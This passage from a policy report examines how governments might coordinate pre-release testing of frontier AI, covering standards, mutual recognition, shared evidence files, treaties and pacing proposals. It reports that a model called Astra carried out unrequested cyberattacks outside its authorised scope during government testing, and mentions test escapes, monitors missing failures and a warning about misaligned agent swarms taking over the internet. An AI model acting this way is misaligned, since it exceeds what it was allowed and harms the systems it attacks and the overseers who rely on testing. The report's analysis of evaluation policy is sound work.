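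Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, predicts that some AI development will move to places with lighter rules. Moving alone would not avoid most of these rules, because they depend on where a company offers its model. New York's act, for example, covers a frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Relocation helps mainly when a company uses its model internally. Fattahi also expects developers to make different models for different jurisdictions. That would weaken the tests, since a result for one version may not hold for another.

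The supposed benefit of fragmentation is that governments can try different rules and learn from the results. CSIS calls the states test beds, but it also describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their bills toward disclosure after California had settled on it. Governments can learn little by comparing three nearly identical laws. The Illinois audit is the main variation, and its first results won't arrive before 2028.

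The better argument for fragmentation is that it protects against one bad rule or one failing institution. The American testing centre, now called CAISSI, hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it had been the world's only government tester, the public would probably not have learned how often Astra carried out attacks nobody had requested. The protection worked the other way in September, when AISI lost access to new models but American testers kept theirs.

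Fattahi wrote in January that global harmonisation was very unlikely without a major AI incident. The July break-ins were arguably such an incident. By early December, California, the Commission and the US agencies had responded to them separately.

### Whether the strictest rule becomes the standard

Fragmentation would matter less if companies followed the strictest rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect". The EU's market is too valuable for most large companies to leave, and its rules are often strict. Companies apply those rules everywhere if making a separate product for Europe would cost more. They may then press their own governments to adopt similar rules, so that domestic competitors bear the same costs.

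For AI, much depends on what a company can separate by market. Training is so expensive that the invented developer would want to sell the same model in Paris and Chicago, so it would also learn something about its American product from an evaluation for the EU. It can easily separate documents, sending the AI Office a detailed Model Report and publishing only the summaries California requires. It can also separate launch dates by releasing the model in the United States first.

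Fattahi expects EU requirements to be the "de facto ceiling" for companies' global operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) similarly says that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. Both claims are plausible, but neither source measures what companies do.

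CSIS argues that the laws look alike because they developed in parallel and influenced each other, not because of the Brussels effect. The first influential document was President Biden's order of October 2023, whose compute threshold became a reference point for the EU's negotiators. Some of the same people were then involved in several texts, and the same few companies lobbied in every jurisdiction. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53 and was vice-chair of another working group on the Code.

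The timing supports CSIS's account, since major developers were publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed. The content of the state laws supports it too, since they leave out the EU's societal risks. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an early version of SB 53 that would have had California's attorney general report dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, a weaker form of the EU's power to designate models. But CSIS has a reason to prefer this account, because it wants Washington to adopt these rules and warns against seeing them as European imports.

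There is also some evidence of direct European influence. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a separate Illinois bill would have counted developers as complying with part of the state's rules if they agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the basis for the EU's Code. The act that Illinois passed has no such clause and accepts only federal rules as a substitute.

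CSIS seems right about where the laws came from. Bradford's Brussels effect could still change how companies test from now on, because the Code makes outside evaluation the default and a developer has little reason to hide a useful result from its own American staff. But it can only spread what the EU demands, which doesn't include an alignment pass mark or approval before release. It also depends on companies believing the Commission will enforce the rules. If companies that had no outside evaluators before August 2026 start to use them even for models they launch first in the United States, the Brussels effect will be the most likely reason.

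## Routes to common testing requirements, and their obstacles

If the Brussels effect extends to AI, European rules will spread without any other government agreeing to them. Governments could also set common requirements deliberately, by writing technical standards together, accepting each other's evaluators, reading the same evidence file or signing an international agreement. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a shared alignment test.

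### Shared technical standards

A technical standard sets out how to run a test, so different countries can refer to one method in their laws instead of each inventing their own. Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies. More than 35 of these bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and China, sent experts to the committee's April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

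The committee is writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO has published one part, which applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). A part on verification and validation reached its final draft in 2026 (ISO, 2026), and one on red teaming has been in preparation since at least April 2025. Singapore proposed a part on systems that answer text prompts with text, and it was still a working-group draft in June.

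None of the published summaries mentions alignment. The Singaporean proposal comes closest, because ISO says it covers quality, including safety, with methods such as red teaming. But like China's content standard, it seems to concern what a model writes, so it would probably help little in testing agents for actions such as breaking into a server.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of a voluntary US guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026. These benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks for which software grades a model's responses. NIST also plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

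In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of AI institutes, built on that draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide does not cover propensity evaluations (its term for tests of what a model tends to do), safeguard tests, agent tests or the interpretation of results. The network may cover them later. For now, its ten members share guidance mainly on capability tests, which are easier to automate.

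That guidance is hard to apply to alignment tests. The network says testers should score all models' answers the same way, but may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance. An alignment test has no best prompt. When AISI gave Astra clearer instructions, its rate of unrequested attacks fell from 12% to 0.4%, and both figures describe the model accurately. A standard would have to specify a range of instructions similar to those customers write.

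It would also have to specify the number of scenarios, not just the number of runs. NIST's AI 800-3 report applies a statistical technique called a mixed model to benchmark results from 22 frontier models. Such a model separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. For an alignment test with k scenarios, each repeated m times, the variance of the average failure rate is roughly

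B/k + W/(k × m),

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance between repeats. Suppose a model never fails in half of all possible scenarios and fails 40% of the time in the other half. Its average failure rate is 20%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.12. A test with 30 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A test with 300 scenarios repeated ten times each has a margin of about 2.6 points, with a tenth as many runs.

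Standards bodies could write rules like this without agreeing on a pass mark. The main difficulty is that alignment tests are expensive to build and hard to grade automatically. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour tests that a machine can score easily.

### Mutual recognition of evaluators and reports

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts an evaluator or a test report that another has approved. Medical device regulators already share audits of manufacturers, and parties to the 1958 Agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. For AI, the European Commission might accept an AISI report as the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice requires.

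Recognising an evaluator is a smaller step than recognising its results. An accreditation body would check that the evaluator has competent staff, secure computers and no financial stake in the developer. A foreign regulator could accept the accreditation and still disagree with the evaluator's conclusion about a particular model.

Some of the demand for qualified evaluators comes from the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* under which qualified third parties would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder. A government agency could then block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk.

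So far, governments are building separate systems. California is creating a registry of AI auditors, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers, and the EU's Code has its own definition of a qualified evaluator. No government appears to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own.

One obstacle is that accreditors have no agreed method for testing alignment, so they cannot examine candidates on it. The network expects automated benchmarks to be among the first tests that new evaluators run. An accreditation scheme based on current guidance would therefore mostly certify people to measure capability.

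Another obstacle is the number of evaluators. There seems to be no reliable count of those qualified to test alignment, but launches in September 2026 give an idea of the demand. Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched at least five models between 1 and 22 September: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each had needed one outside team for the 20 working days before launch, five teams would have been working at once in the last week of August. One team could have done the same 100 days of work in half a year if the launches had been spread out. If the EU, the US and Britain had each insisted on its own team, the companies would have needed 15 teams, rather than five with mutual recognition.

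Evaluators also have to stay independent of the companies that give them access, despite the "soft pressure" that Saurous of METR described. The field is small, and people move between its organisations. Dean Ball, who proposed regulating AI companies instead of models, advised on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues and has since joined OpenAI. That is not improper, but an accreditation scheme would need rules on when an evaluator's staff may go to work for a developer they have tested.

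Mutual recognition could make this problem worse. If every government had to accept evaluators accredited anywhere, a developer could hire one accredited in the country with the weakest rules. California's experts have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors, which would prevent this within the state. To do the same internationally, governments would have to agree on who assigns them.

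### One evidence file for several regulators

Regulators could use the same evidence even if they disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. The evidence in a safety case would be easier to share than the argument, because laws differ on how much risk is acceptable.

No government appears to have formally proposed a common file, but developers already write much of what it would contain. One test can appear in a system card, a Californian public report and the Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The Code also provides a starting point for judging the evidence. According to the network's guide, the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other testers can repeat the test).

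A common core might contain:

- the exact version of the model, and the changes that would make the results out of date;
- the instructions, tools, safeguards and time limit in each test;
- the number of scenarios and runs, and a record of every failure;
- how often the model seemed to recognise a test, and how many failures the monitor is likely to miss;
- any escape or other incident during testing;
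- who ran each test, who paid them and what access they had.

Each regulator would then add what its own law requires.

| Regulator | Additions to the common core |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Manipulation and other systemic risks; the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | A public summary; a confidential account of risks from internal use |
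| US federal government | A score on the classified hacking benchmark |
| China | Results for the 31 content risks; test accounts for officials |
| South Korea | The developer's process for monitoring and responding to incidents |
| Medical device regulators | Tests of the finished device for its intended use |

One entry in the core would give both of AISI's attack rates for Astra and the instructions that produced each. Without repeating the test, the Commission could treat this entry as evidence about loss of control, New York could require a public summary of it, and a regulator assessing a skin-cancer tool might decide it was irrelevant.

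Confidentiality is the main practical problem. A developer may give the AI Office details it would never publish in California or hand to Chinese officials, so the file would need sections with different access rules. Company lawyers would also worry that an admission to one regulator could be used in court elsewhere, especially now that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI.

Each jurisdiction would also have to accept the file under its own law. Illinois, for example, accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own.

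### The Council of Europe convention

Governments could also commit to testing by treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written what it calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 16, parties must require testing "where appropriate" before a system's first use. The article doesn't specify any test, and each party decides when testing is appropriate.

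The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. As of late October only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but not China or South Korea (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

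Parties can also choose how to cover private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to them directly, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the convention would probably not add any tests of frontier models in Europe.

### The US–China channel

After a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

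The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

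The US-China incident channel could help produce a testing agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would likely trigger a notification. AISI's test of Astra counted similar behaviour. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident, testers in both countries could use the same definition of failure.

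Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Some US states have such rules, but Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, which contains the federal version. Other parts of the relationship are getting worse. Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

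### The pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The version Willison describes had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare these tools, not to slow development immediately.

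In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would host embedded outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. They could therefore notice problems like those of July 2026 well before a release.

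Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors act for a public authority with legal powers, but his example of an evaluator, METR, is a private organisation that a company could presumably ask to leave. A law could give embedded evaluators a right to stay and a duty to report to a regulator.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he was not endorsing the whole plan. In November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also proposed legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

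Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Anthropic's lobbying also complicates its case. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have preempted significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. But Amodei's November essay opposes broad preemption, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The company may have changed its position or offered the draft as a compromise.

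The idea of tying a common test to a common response predates these proposals. In one scheme from the paper *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. A company whose model failed would lose less ground to competitors, since it would not have to stop alone. But every company would also have a reason to dispute a rival's failure, because it would have to pause too.

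### Secret tests, open weights and disputed pass marks

A government can't easily accept a score from a test it isn't allowed to see. The US hacking benchmark is classified. According to Conner, it was also still unclear in October whether the federal framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Not all the reasons for hiding test questions from developers apply to allied testers. NIST already runs an evaluation programme that keeps its test data away from the models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Allies could agree to let each other's officials inspect a test without letting developers see it.

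The need to protect trade secrets is both an argument for common testing and an obstacle to it. Alignment evaluators need deep access to a model, and each additional team with that access increases the risk of theft. If five governments accepted a report from one trusted team, the developer would expose less than if each government sent its own. But the developer would still have to trust all five governments with the report.

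Tests also become obsolete as models improve. Astra never attacked the planted shortcut in OpenAI's test. That test can still catch a model that behaves worse than Astra, but it can't show whether a later model behaves better. A standard that took three years to write could easily be based on a test that every new model passes. The standard would last longer if it specified how to build and replace tests.

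Open-weight models have no single release that every regulator can control. The best time to test one is before the developer publishes the weights, so a common rule would depend on the developer's home country. The result would apply only to the original version, so testers would also have to try cheap modifications, such as extra training that removes refusals. Even then, they couldn't cover everything users might do.

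Pass marks also involve value judgements. China's standard requires some refusals that a Western test might count as failures. Alignment tests raise less obvious disagreements. Astra often asked for permission before an attack outside its authorised scope. One regulator might want a model to ask every time, while another might worry that users would start to approve requests without reading them.

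Even within one country, people want different things from a test. When NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed to research on the reliability of AI agents. Civil rights groups sought to "strengthen and expand" the guidance in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

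### Whether to harmonise now

The best argument for waiting is that a common rule could entrench a weak test everywhere at once. If governments had turned the network's July guidance into a legal requirement, the common test would have mainly measured capability, and developers could have presented a pass as official evidence of safety. A single test would also have hidden the disagreement over Astra, which outsiders know about only because OpenAI and AISI built different tests.

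But waiting is also risky, because developers keep releasing models in the meantime. AISI lost early access to several of the newest models in September, and no law required the developers to find another independent tester. Amodei wrote that month that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. This is a personal estimate from someone who sells the technology, and it may well be too short. International rules usually take much longer, though. Device regulators took five years to get from a working group to the results of their shared audit pilot. A similar effort starting now would finish in late 2031.

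These arguments apply to different parts of a rule. A common pass mark for alignment would be premature, but governments know enough to agree on a reporting format, secure test environments, and a requirement to let an independent party test the most capable models before release, because none of these depends on which alignment test turns out to be best. They could also require two tests from separate teams, which would preserve the kind of disagreement that was informative about Astra. Finally, they could make the rule lapse on a set date unless they renew it.

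Developers could object that this would double the cost of outside evaluation when evaluators are already scarce. The objection is fair for minor updates, which the rule could exempt. A more serious weakness is that better evidence would not by itself stop a dangerous release, because each government would still have to decide what to do about a bad result.
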